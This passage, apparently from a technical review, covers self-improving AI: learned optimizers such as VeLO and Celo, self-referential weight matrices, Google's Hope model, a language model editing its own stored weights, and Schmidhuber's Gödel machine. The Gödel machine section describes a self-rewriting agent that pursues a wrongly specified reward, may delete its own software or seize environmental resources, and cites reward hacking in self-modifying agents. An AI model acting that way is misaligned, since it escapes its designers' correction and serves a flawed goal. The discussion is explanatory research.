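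They then moved to a mixture of four small image tasks. VeLO trained one of the simpler optimizer designs about as well as tuned Adam did. When it trained an optimizer with the same design as its own on these tasks, with a batch size of 32, training diverged. They suspected that noisy gradient estimates were the cause, so they raised the batch size to 128 to average out more of the noise. Training became much more stable, though VeLO still did slightly worse than well-tuned Adam.

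For the full-scale test, the researchers used about 4,000 machines and had VeLO train a new optimizer of the same design, through the same kind of meta-training that had produced VeLO. The meta-loss fell at first, and the new optimizer came to match tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, but training diverged after about 500 updates.

The researchers then kept the set-up but replaced the optimizer being trained with one of the simpler 2020 design. VeLO trained this simpler optimizer for three days, and it kept improving. It matched tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks but did no better than that. Metz and colleagues call this a promising first result, although the cost of the runs ruled out careful study. Overall, they conclude that "the goal of self-improving optimizers is currently out of reach".

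### Why the retraining run diverged

According to Metz and colleagues, VeLO failed because training an optimizer is too unlike the tasks in its meta-training. Those tasks included training optimizers, but only much easier versions.

| | Optimizer-training tasks in VeLO's meta-training | Retraining VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| What VeLO had to train | The settings of gradient descent or Adam, or a small per-parameter network | An LSTM that generates the weights of other networks |
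| Inner tasks | Small, simple image classifiers | Many kinds of model, including language models |
| Length of inner runs | 1 to 100 steps | 200 to 20,000 steps or more |
| Inner runs per update | 1 to 8 | 20,480 |

The researchers suspected the hypernetwork in particular. It multiplies the output of one network into the workings of another, so a small change to its parameters can have a large effect. The test with the 2020 design supports their suspicion, because that design has no hypernetwork and VeLO could train it in the same set-up.

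Noise may also have contributed. The retraining run used batches of 20,480 tasks, and in the original run the researchers had seen divergence at twice that size, which they dealt with by doubling the batch. Adam might also have diverged in the retraining set-up, but the paper reports no matching run with Adam as the trainer. The published results therefore don't show how much of the failure was due to VeLO and how much to a difficult set-up.

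Huang and colleagues describe a more general source of instability in any meta-training with long inner runs. If the learned optimizer makes an error ε(n) at inner step n, its distance from the ideal parameters at a later step m is roughly

w(m) − w*(m) ≈ Σ C(n, m) · ε(n),

where the sum covers all steps before m, and C(n, m) is how much an error at step n has grown or shrunk by step m. Late steps collect the errors of all the earlier ones, so they are the most likely to diverge, especially early in meta-training when the update rule is still poor. A diverging inner run then produces a very large meta-gradient. This distorts the running averages that the outer optimizer keeps, and the distortion can last after the inner loss has recovered.

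The same thing can happen when Adam runs the outer loop, but Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so one extreme gradient cannot produce an extreme step. VeLO has no such fixed limit, and it multiplies each update by the overall size of the tensor it is changing, so parameters that grow can receive larger steps and grow further. On a language model with 100 million parameters, Metz and colleagues traced many diverging runs to internal values that grew without limit, which they stopped by adding a small penalty on large weights. They do not say whether they tried this in the retraining run, so it is unclear whether similar growth caused that failure.

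People also had less control over the retraining run. In the step-size example, a person could fix a diverging loop by lowering the outer step size. Google's researchers adjusted Adam's step size during the original run for similar reasons. VeLO, however, chooses its own step sizes and lets the user set only the number of steps. Having so few settings is convenient on familiar tasks but makes VeLO harder to correct on unfamiliar ones.

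### Learned optimizers since VeLO

Research after VeLO has mostly aimed for optimizers that take less compute to meta-train and work on larger models. In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) introduced Celo, which took only 24 GPU-hours to meta-train. They first trained an update rule, then froze it and trained a small LSTM that controls the overall step size. They also multiplied the inner models' parameters by random factors, which changes how the models respond to training and so gives four tasks the variety of many more.

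The Celo paper tested Celo on 17 tasks and divided tuned Adam's final loss by Celo's, so a score above 1 is better than Adam. Celo's average score, leaving out the top and bottom quarters, was 1.20. VeLO's design scored 0.96 when meta-trained on the same small budget. The paper's claim that Celo outperforms VeLO rests on this kind of comparison with small retrained versions. The VeLO that Google released scored 1.41, though the test tasks resembled its meta-training tasks and not Celo's.

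μLO (2024) applies a set of rules called μP to learned optimizers. These rules adjust a network's starting weights and step sizes to its width, so that an optimizer meta-trained on narrow networks also works on wide ones. PyLO (2025) is a library that makes learned optimizers available in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for machine-learning research. Google had released VeLO for a different framework, JAX.

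The strongest recent results come from optimizers that are only partly learned. Celo2, the 2026 successor to Celo, uses Muon's orthogonalization step, which evens out an update so that a few directions do not dominate it, and leaves some parameters to AdamW. In one comparison on a language model with 124 million parameters, Moudgil and colleagues made Celo2 and Muon differ only in what they orthogonalized, which was the output of a learned network for Celo2 and a running average of gradients for Muon. The final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned part made almost no difference to the final loss.

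Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 with a new meta-training method called ELO, published in July 2026. Their version beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. They report that hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice. Even a learned optimizer that could train itself would therefore have to beat AdamW and Muon before it made much difference to frontier models.

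There is little evidence that any learned optimizer like VeLO has since trained optimizers of the same kind stably at scale. The closest positive result is the 2022 learned evolution strategy that trained itself from a random start, but it is tiny and does not use gradients.

One of Celo's 17 test tasks was to train a small learned optimizer, similar to the update rule inside Celo but without the LSTM. The researchers didn't report a separate score for this task, but the averages rule out a complete failure. With scores capped at 1, Celo averaged 0.99 over all 17 tasks, and a zero on any one of them would have limited the average to about 0.94. Celo can therefore train a simple optimizer on one small problem, as VeLO could in most of Google's tests. This is much easier than retraining Celo itself, for which the researchers used Adam.

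ELO depends on hand-designed optimizers even more. It restarts many inner runs from a saved point just before the loss stopped improving, so that the learned optimizer gets more practice on the late steps where errors build up. With frequent restarts, this alone made meta-training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore added an "expert", either AdamW or Muon, and at each inner step they set the model's parameters to

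w(n+1) = (1 − α) · w_expert + α · w_learned,

where w_expert and w_learned are the parameters after the expert's step and the learned optimizer's step. α rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. At first the expert does all the work and the learned optimizer learns to imitate the direction and size of its steps. By the end, the learned optimizer works alone and trains only on how well it does the task. AdamW also makes the updates in the outer loop, so ELO relies on hand-designed rules in both loops.

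## Neural networks that change all their own weights

VeLO's parameters stay fixed while it trains a model, and only a separate round of meta-training can change them. In a self-referential network, by contrast, the weights also compute changes to themselves while the network runs. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber showed how such a network could work in principle.

### Reading and writing one weight at a time

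Schmidhuber's design is a recurrent network, which passes its own activity back to itself at every time step. Each connection has a binary address, like a memory cell in a computer, so a network with 1,000 connections needs ten-bit addresses. One group of units outputs the address of a weight to read, and an input unit receives that weight's current value at the next step. Another group outputs the address of a weight to change, and a further unit outputs the size of the change, Δ. Other inputs carry the network's errors on its task, so the changes can depend on how well it is performing.

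If a is the address for reading and m the address for writing, the rules are:

value read = sum over all weights of g(‖a − address of w‖²) · w

new w = w + Δ · g(‖m − address of w‖²)

The function g equals 1 when two addresses match and falls quickly to about 0 when they differ. In effect, the network reads one weight and changes one weight per step. Because g is smooth, researchers can calculate how the errors depend on the network's initial weights.

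A network with random weights would make random changes to itself, so after each training sequence, gradient descent adjusts the initial weights to lower the total error. The adjustment accounts for every change the network made to itself during the sequence. The network can then change its weights, the way it changes them, and so on, but gradient descent, a hand-designed rule, has to find the starting weights that make these changes useful.

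Schmidhuber called his paper a thought experiment, and it reports no test runs. He warned that training could easily get stuck in poor solutions. Training would also be very slow, because it would have to track how every current weight depends on every initial one. He calculated that the computation per time step grows with n² · log n, where n is the number of connections. That is roughly ten million operations for 1,000 connections and 20 trillion for a million.

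### Fast weights and DeltaNet

A related idea from the same period, the fast weight programmer, turned out to be more practical. It consists of two networks, a slow one that learns by gradient descent and a fast one whose weights the slow one sets while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces it to a system from 1991. The slow network outputs two lists of numbers, and multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other (an outer product) gives a change to the fast network's whole weight matrix at once. Researchers later found that this calculation is equivalent to a less compute-intensive variant of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

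DeltaNet, from 2021, is a modern fast weight programmer. For each input x, a slow matrix computes a key k, a value v, a query q and a learning rate β. The fast matrix W then goes through three steps:

1. v̄ = W φ(k)
2. new W = W + sigmoid(β) · (v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ
3. y = (new W) φ(q)

The fast matrix works as a memory that stores values under keys. Step 1 looks up the value currently stored under the key. Step 2 moves this value towards the new one, and the sigmoid function turns β into a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far it moves. Step 3 uses the query to read out the layer's output, y. The function φ makes the entries of a key or query positive and scales them to add up to 1, which keeps the updates stable.

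The fast matrix usually starts at zero and changes with every input, but the slow matrix stays as it was after training. The same input to the layer therefore always produces the same key, value and learning rate, whatever the network has seen before. Irie and colleagues had already built a version in which another network programs the slow matrix, but the weights of the top level stay fixed however many levels there are.

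### The 2022 matrix, equation by equation

Irie and colleagues removed the levels by having a single matrix do all the work:

1. y, k, q, β = W φ(x)
2. v̄ = W φ(k)
3. v = W φ(q)
4. new W = W + sigmoid(β) · (v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ

In the first line, the matrix produces the layer's output along with a key, a query and a learning rate. The next two lines apply the same matrix to the key and the query. The last line is DeltaNet's update, except that the matrix itself produces the new value. Because v and v̄ have an entry for every row of W, the update changes every row, including those that produce the key, query and learning rate.

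In a small example with made-up numbers, the input has two numbers and the output has one, so the matrix has two columns and six rows. To keep the arithmetic simple, φ leaves the input unchanged and turns the larger number in a key or query into 1 and the smaller into 0. (The real function usually gives a mixture, such as 0.8 and 0.2.) Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0) gives column 1, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives column 2. The input is (1, 0) every time.

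| Row | Column 2 | Column 1 at the start | Column 1 after one update | Column 1 after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.73 |
| Key, first entry | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Key, second entry | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Query, first entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query, second entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate, β | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 |

At the first step, the output is 1. The key (2, 0) selects column 1 and the query (0, 1) selects column 2, so column 1 moves towards column 2. Since β is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5, and column 1 moves halfway.

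The move also changes the learning rate. At the second step, β is 1 and its sigmoid is 0.73, so column 1 moves 73% of the remaining distance. By the third step, the key has changed enough to select column 2, the same column the query selects. Then v equals v̄, so the update is zero and the matrix stops changing for this input. In DeltaNet, the key and learning rate would have been the same at all three steps.

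Nothing in the example makes 2.73 a good answer. Whether the changes help depends on the initial weights, and gradient descent sets those.

The equations also limit what the matrix can become. Putting lines 2 and 3 into line 4 gives

new W = W · [I + sigmoid(β) · (φ(q) − φ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ],

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves W as it is. Each update therefore only mixes columns that the matrix already has. A row that starts as all zeros stays that way, for instance. Every weight can change, but the matrix cannot reach every possible set of weights, and training chose the columns that it has to work with.

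### What outlasts an episode

Irie and colleagues trained the matrix's initial values with Adam. The matrix changes itself during each image sequence or game, then resets to those values and loses whatever it learned. The changes it makes in one episode therefore can't improve how it changes itself in the next, and all the lasting improvement comes from Adam.

The layer is also only one part of a larger model, which does not change all of its own weights. In the image tests, an ordinary convolutional network first extracts features from each picture, and ordinary feed-forward layers sit between the self-referential ones. The weights of these ordinary parts do not change after training. Irie and colleagues say their matrix could in principle replace these parts too, but convolutions would need new low-level code.

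### How it compares with DeltaNet

DeltaNet is a good comparison because some of its weights also change during a run, but its slow matrix stays fixed. Irie and colleagues first compared the two on few-shot image classification. The model sees one or five labelled examples from each of five new classes, then classifies another image. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The datasets were Omniglot (handwritten characters), Mini-ImageNet (photographs) and FC100 (small photographs).

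In a harder test, the model processed a stream of images that switched from one dataset to the other partway through. It had to classify each image and received the correct answer one step later. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Self-referential matrix | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples | 61.4 | 62.7 |
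| FC100, five examples | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Stream starting with Omniglot: Omniglot part | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Stream starting with Omniglot: Mini-ImageNet part | 53.3 | 50.4 |
| Stream starting with Mini-ImageNet: Mini-ImageNet part | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| Stream starting with Mini-ImageNet: Omniglot part | 92.9 | 92.2 |

On single datasets the two models performed about equally, although the self-referential model for Mini-ImageNet had fewer parameters (3.6 million against 5.5 million). HyperTransformer, a method designed for few-shot learning, outperformed both on Mini-ImageNet, with 67.1% accuracy from five examples.

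Irie and colleagues interpret the self-referential model's 2.9-point lead after the switch to Mini-ImageNet as a sign of rapid adaptation. But the model led by almost as much (2.8 points) when Mini-ImageNet came first, before any switch, so most of the lead must have another cause, such as training on two datasets at once. The lead on Omniglot did grow, from 0.1 points when Omniglot came first to 0.7 when it came second, which is weak evidence for better adaptation. Many training runs also got stuck, and the published confidence intervals do not cover differences between runs.

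The researchers also trained models to play six video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each model learned all six games on 200 levels per game and was then tested on levels it had not seen. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Weights that change during a game | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | None | 22.5 | 16.4 |
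| LSTM | None | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential layer with its updates removed | None | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Self-referential layer, reset every 50 steps | Whole layer, for 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | Fast matrix only | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential layer | Whole layer, for the whole game | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Removing self-modification cut the score on new levels from 20.0 to 15.3. DeltaNet scored 18.6, so most of the benefit of self-modification seems to come from letting some weights change during a game. Letting all the layer's weights change added another 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either score (1.7 and 1.8).

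Resetting the weights every 50 steps removed nearly all the benefit, so the changes apparently have to build up over a whole game to be useful. In the game Bigfish, the model scored 9.0 on new levels with self-modification and 4.7 without it. Models trained on Bigfish alone did about equally well with and without self-modification. Self-modification therefore seems to have helped one model adjust to whichever of the six games it was playing.

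The extra flexibility also made the self-referential model slower in the game experiments, where it processed about 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the LSTM. In the few-shot image tests, all three ran at similar speeds.

Irie and colleagues found that the learning rates the matrix set for itself in the games stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, though they could have been anywhere between 0 and 1, so the matrix varied them little. They say that none of their tasks was designed to measure self-improvement, and they planned to develop some that were. They also note that nothing guarantees that the matrix's changes to itself will keep serving the objective it was trained for.

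### Removing the outer learner

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without Adam as well. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts from a self-referential network with random weights, which changes itself as it runs. The software saves the changed network as a new version, then picks a version to run next, favouring those that have earned more reward. No outside rule computes the weight changes. Copies of the same version change in different ways because of chance events in the task and in the network's choice of actions, so the software always has different versions to choose from.

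The network had three layers with 32 hidden units each and ran for 1,000 steps at a time. The researchers first tested it on a very simple bandit problem with two options, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds, one version always chose the rewarded option, but this was no better than the random-noise control (hill climbing) described earlier. Self-modification did beat that control on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, where the network learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that selection had favoured versions that were good at improving themselves as well as at balancing the pole.

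In a third test, the rewarded option changed at random times. Versions of the network that received the reward as an input learned to switch when the rewarded option changed, but versions without that input could not. The versions that switched had acquired a simple learning rule of their own, without gradient descent.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber are unsure whether their selection procedure is itself a minimal meta-optimizer. An optimizer normally determines how a solution changes in response to feedback, whereas here the network makes all the changes. But people chose the reward and the rule that gives better versions more running time, and the network could not change either. Whether or not the selection procedure counts as a meta-optimizer, it is fixed, as are the network's architecture and the form of its update.

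### Why a network with fixed weights can do the same

Many networks with fixed weights also learn while they run. A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. It keeps what it has learned in temporary memory, not in its weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a network of this general kind can imitate any self-referential network.

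The proof works by construction. Take a self-referential network whose variables, including all its weights, are φ. Build a second network with fixed weights and a memory large enough to hold φ, and put the first network's starting values in this memory. Then choose the fixed weights so that, at each step, the second network

1. reads φ from its memory,
2. computes the output and the new φ as the first network would, and
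3. writes the new φ back to its memory.

Both networks then give the same outputs for any sequence of inputs. Computers do something similar when they run a program that edits itself. The program is data in memory, and the processor that runs it does not change. The reverse also holds, because a network with fixed weights is a self-referential network that does not change some of its variables.

The proof concerns what the two kinds of network can represent. It assumes that the ordinary network can be as large as necessary, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. An ordinary recurrent layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 numbers of working memory, while a self-referential layer of the same width can use its millions of weights as memory. This could make self-reference a better design in practice, even though a large enough ordinary network could do the same things.

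The equivalence also assumes that an outer learner sets the starting values. Without one, any weight the network cannot change keeps its starting value, so Kirsch and Schmidhuber needed a self-referential network for their method. But when gradient descent does the training, "changes its own weights" mostly describes where a network stores what it learns, and a law based only on weights would treat two systems differently even if they behaved identically.

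### Nested Learning and Hope

The best-known successor comes from Google. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each updating at its own pace. The researchers wanted to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to design a language model called Hope.

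In a standard Transformer, fixed matrices turn each word into a key, a value and a query. Hope replaces most of these matrices with small networks, called memories, that continue to learn as the model reads. One memory stores content, and others produce the keys, the values, the learning rate η and a retention factor α, which controls how much old content survives. In the simplest version, where each memory is a single matrix M, the update is

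new M = M (αI − η k kᵀ) − η (M k − M v) kᵀ.

The last part is a gradient step, which moves the memory's response to the key, M k, towards a target that the memory itself produced, M v. Behrouz and colleagues based this on the work of Schmidhuber and Irie. They say that a version whose memories adapt but all share the same target would still not be self-modifying.

Some parts of Hope do not modify themselves. Behrouz and colleagues describe the projection that produces queries as the only one that doesn't adapt. The outer training loop, which uses AdamW, sets the starting state of every memory. Hope also processes text in chunks, and within a chunk it computes all keys, values and learning rates from the memories as they stood at the end of the previous chunk. This allows much faster training on parallel hardware, but it also means that changes to the memories do not affect how Hope learns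 until the next chunk.

The largest version of Hope had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words). It averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, Google's earlier memory-based design, and 53.4% for a standard Transformer. Transformers were better at retrieving exact details from text, scoring 67.3% on one such test, compared with 41.9% for Hope.

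Hope has a second new component, a chain of feed-forward layers that update at different intervals, so the comparison with Titans does not isolate the effect of self-modification. The researchers therefore removed parts of Hope one at a time. Perplexity in the table below measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Version of Hope | Perplexity | Accuracy on reasoning tests |
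|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Keys from a fixed projection | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| Values from a fixed projection | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| Queries from a fixed projection | 12.19 | 57.4% |
| Without the chain of layers | 13.04 | 57.3% |

Letting the keys and values adapt improved accuracy by up to 3 points. The row for queries implies that the complete version also adapted its queries, which conflicts with the description of the design. None of the versions tests the feature that Behrouz and colleagues consider essential to self-modification. To test it, they would have to give all the memories the same target and leave the rest of the design unchanged. The results are therefore stronger evidence for adaptive memories than for self-modification as the researchers define it.

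The most striking results on continual learning have even less to do with self-modification. Hope did better than other continual-learning methods in tests that kept adding new categories to a text classifier. The Hope models in these tests were existing Llama models in which the researchers changed only the feed-forward layers. They did not include the self-modifying memories, and the gains came from layers that update at different speeds.

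Behrouz and colleagues also tested the 2022 matrix on artificial languages. One task, parity, is to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers failed it, and DeltaNet scored 98.2% on one set of strings but 10.1% on another. The 2022 matrix and Hope scored 100% on both sets and on every other language in the test, as did the LSTM, an ordinary recurrent network with fixed weights. Self-reference thus gave the matrix an ability that DeltaNet lacked, but the LSTM has it too, as the equivalence proof would suggest. Hope's advantage over the LSTM and the 2022 matrix is that its training can run in parallel.

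### Keeping self-modification stable

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, applied Hope's update to image recognition and found that the model diverged early in training. They explain the problem by rewriting the update as a multiplication:

new M = M · [αI − η k kᵀ − η (k − v) kᵀ].

If the expression in brackets enlarges the memory, the larger memory produces larger keys and values, which can make the next step larger still. For example, suppose the key has length 1, the value is its exact opposite, α is 0.9 and η is 1. One update then multiplies the part of the memory that responds to this key by −2.1, so ten such updates would make that part more than 1,600 times as large.

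The researchers added a formula that caps η at about (1 − α) divided by the distance between key and value. In the example, the cap is 0.05 and the multiplier becomes 0.75, so the memory shrinks. They proved that a memory can't grow at any step if the cap is combined with a second limit and keys have length 1 or less. Training failed when they removed the cap, but removing the second limit didn't affect accuracy. The self-modifying system worked only after people limited its step size, as with the gradient clipping in Google's 2020 experiment.

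VisionHOPE also measures more cleanly what self-modification adds. In one model, Peng and colleagues kept the content memory adaptive but froze the memories that control how it learns. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, fell from 82.3% to 81.7%. It was 81.9% when they froze only the key and value memories, and 82.0% when they froze only the learning-rate and retention memories. The benefit is small, and the memories return to their learned starting values with every new image.

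Other researchers use the term "self-modifying" for systems that leave more of the network fixed. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) describes a network in which only some weights change during use. A small control network receives feedback on whether each answer was right and outputs a single number that scales these changes. Gradient descent sets the weights of the control network and the other fixed weights, while the changeable weights return to zero at the start of each episode. In one test, the network learned from neighbouring pairs in a ranking of eight items and then correctly ordered pairs it had never seen together. The system controls when it learns, but unlike the 2022 matrix, it cannot change its control network.

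Networks that copy themselves have had similar trouble with stability. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) describes "neural network quines", which predict their own weights. Copying errors built up over some generations until the networks could no longer do their other tasks. Replication became stable when the networks passed on part of their weights unchanged and generated only the rest.

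### A language model that edits its stored weights

Apart from Kirsch and Schmidhuber's small networks and the self-copying networks, the systems described so far lose their changes when an episode or a text ends. Fan, He and colleagues (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, November 2026) tested lasting changes in a much larger model from Qwen3.5, a family of open models with layers of a later DeltaNet variant. These models already have fast weights that change as they read, but the experiment tested changes to their stored weights, which normally stay the same after training.

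The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and access to its own weights through a programming environment. The model could write code to inspect and change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited and original versions. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, so every change had to come from code the model wrote. It also blocked changes to the input and output layers and to the final normalization. Before submitting an edit, the model received the edited version's results on a reserved set of problems.

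In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in three. Two of the submitted edits made the model significantly better on 490 new problems, and the best raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Part of the improvement came from the edited models running out of tokens less often before giving an answer. The original model often did so, in one case after repeating the same sentence 549 times.

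Smaller models in the same family failed to improve themselves. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they reduced its test scores to zero, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In another experiment, the researchers took a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model and replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which left the copy able to solve almost nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and repaired it well enough to restore 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, although it had worked only with mathematics problems.

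This is self-improvement in a more ordinary sense than anything the 2022 matrix does, because the edits produce a better model that anyone can save and use. Fan and colleagues call it a step towards recursive self-improvement. But so far every session has started from the original weights, and the original model has done all the editing. The researchers have not tested whether an improved model is better at improving itself.

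## The Gödel machine, which may rewrite itself only after a proof

The language model that edited its own weights kept or withdrew each edit based on test results, but good results on a limited set of problems can be luck. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself, and it must derive that proof from a formal description of itself and its surroundings.

### A program that contains its own description

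A Gödel machine is a computer with a single life of T steps. Its program, which Schmidhuber calls p, divides the computing time between the proof searcher and the problem solver, which receives inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards. The usual goal at any moment is to maximize

u = expected value of r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T),

where r is the reward at each step. The designer can choose another utility function, such as one based on the worst case, as long as it has a formal definition.

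The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements that it may use without proof. The designer supplies six kinds.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the memory | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Initial state | The starting contents of the memory, including all of p | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
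| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's outputs | Inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Rewards and costs | What inputs, computations and actions are worth | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Utility | The overall goal | Expected total reward over the remaining life |
| Reasoning | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text strings | The standard axioms of probability theory |

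The axioms are part of p, and they also describe p. This is possible because a program can contain everything it needs to print its own source code.

The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs called proof techniques. Their instructions can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of logic to two earlier lines, delete a line, or propose a rewrite. Another instruction records what part of the memory currently contains as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn what it outputs. No instruction can add an invalid line, so every finished proof follows from the axioms and the recorded observations.

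The search ends when a proof reaches a target theorem, which has the form

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁).

t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If the check finishes early enough, the machine waits until t₁ has passed, then hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can overwrite anything except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the incoming data.

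### One rewrite, step by step

For example, a Gödel machine might run for 10,000 steps and add up lists of 100 consecutive whole numbers, such as 7 to 106. A new list arrives every 5 steps, and each correct total earns one point. The original problem solver adds the numbers one by one, which takes 100 steps. Since the proof searcher uses half of the computing time, the machine earns only one point every 200 steps.

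Shortly before step 2,000, the searcher tries a rewrite that makes two changes. It replaces the adding loop with the formula 100 × (first number) + 4,950, which takes 5 steps. It also deletes the proof searcher, so the new solver gets all of the computing time. Installing any rewrite takes 100 steps. The proof goes like this:

1. By arithmetic, a + (a + 1) + … + (a + 99) = 100a + 4,950 for every a, so the formula always gives the right total.
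2. By the hardware and initial-state axioms, the new code needs 5 steps per list, while the old program needs 200.
3. By the environment and reward axioms, no program can earn more than one point every 5 steps.
4. Switching at step 2,000 leaves 7,900 steps after installation, which are worth 7,900 / 5 = 1,580 points.
5. If the machine keeps the old code and never finds another rewrite, it earns 8,000 / 200 = 40 points.
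6. If it searches for k more steps and then installs a different rewrite, it earns k/200 points during the search and at most (7,900 − k)/5 afterwards. This total is below 1,580 for every k above zero.

Switching now is therefore worth more than continuing, so the machine makes the rewrite. An ordinary comparison of the old and new code would stop at step 5, but the target theorem also requires step 6, which covers everything the searcher might find if it kept going. Step 6 was easy here only because the environment sets a simple limit on what any program can earn.

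### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main result is the Global Optimality Theorem. If the utility function is formally defined and the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction), then any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The proof relies on the point in step 6 that the value of continuing already includes all later rewrites. If a much better one were coming, the inequality would be false and the machine could not prove it.

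Consistency alone does not justify that last step, because consistent axioms can still be false. For example, the axiom that every list is consecutive does not contradict the toy machine's other axioms, even if some real lists are not consecutive. To guarantee a real improvement, the axioms must also be true of the hardware, the code and the environment.

A rewrite is "optimal" here if it is better than continuing with the present program, so it may still be far from the best program possible. Suppose the toy machine first finds a rewrite that installs a slower formula, taking 10 steps per list, and ends the search. Switching to it is worth 790 points, while waiting is worth only about 700 if the searcher would need another 4,500 steps to find the fast formula. A machine that could prove this would switch to the slow formula and never get the fast one. A weaker searcher gains less by waiting,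 so a mediocre rewrite can more easily count as globally optimal.

The theorem also covers rewrites of the proof searcher, because the searcher is part of p and the utility of a switch includes all the consequences of having a different searcher, or none. The machine therefore needs no separate level of rules for changing its rules. Schmidhuber contrasts this with earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, whose proof searchers are fixed. Those designs are as fast as possible except for constant delays, but the delays can exceed 10^1000 steps, and the programs can never remove them. A Gödel machine could remove such a delay from its own code if it found a proof that doing so would help.

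### Unprovable improvements, false axioms and wrong goals

In 1931, Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore have to ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about such rewrites either. But people often adopt improvements without a proof, as engineers did when they chose the optimizers Adam and Muon because they did well in experiments. A Gödel machine can also learn from experiments, but only if its designer writes environment axioms that establish what past results imply about future ones.

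Finding the proof can also take too long. Schmidhuber's first searcher gives each proof technique a share of the search time, and longer techniques get smaller shares. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 10^20. The search takes about 10^20 times as long as running that technique alone. At a billion steps per second, this is over 3,000 years for every step the technique needs. The searcher is optimal in the sense that this factor does not grow as the problems get harder, which is little help in practice. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them.

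False axioms can make a proved rewrite harmful. Suppose that from step 2,200 on, the toy machine's lists contain arbitrary numbers. The new formula earns 20 points before the change and then gives wrong answers. The old loop could add any list, so it would have gone on to earn 40. The machine also deleted its proof searcher, so it cannot replace the formula. A designer could have avoided this with an axiom that gave some probability to a change in the lists, but would have had to think of that possibility first.

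The machine can change its utility function only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standards. This prevents it from giving itself an easier goal, but it also protects a mistake in the original goal, so a machine whose reward measures the wrong thing will use its proofs to pursue that reward. In some environments the best way to collect reward is to repeat one simple action forever, and Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine might then delete most of its own software. A machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware from whatever was available in its environment. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) mentions earlier safety research that found two problems in self-modifying agents, reward hacking (getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage) and self-termination.

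The fixed part of a Gödel machine, in the sense used for the other systems, is very small. After a successful proof, the machine can rewrite everything except the hardware and its reserved memory. The original axioms and utility function still influence later rewrites, because they determine which first rewrite the machine can approve, and that rewrite determines what can follow.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

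A machine that rewrites its proof searcher has to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, studied this problem for agents that build successors like themselves. They called these agents "tiling" because each generation repeats the pattern of the last. They found that the most straightforward version runs into a limit of formal logic, which they named the Löbian obstacle.

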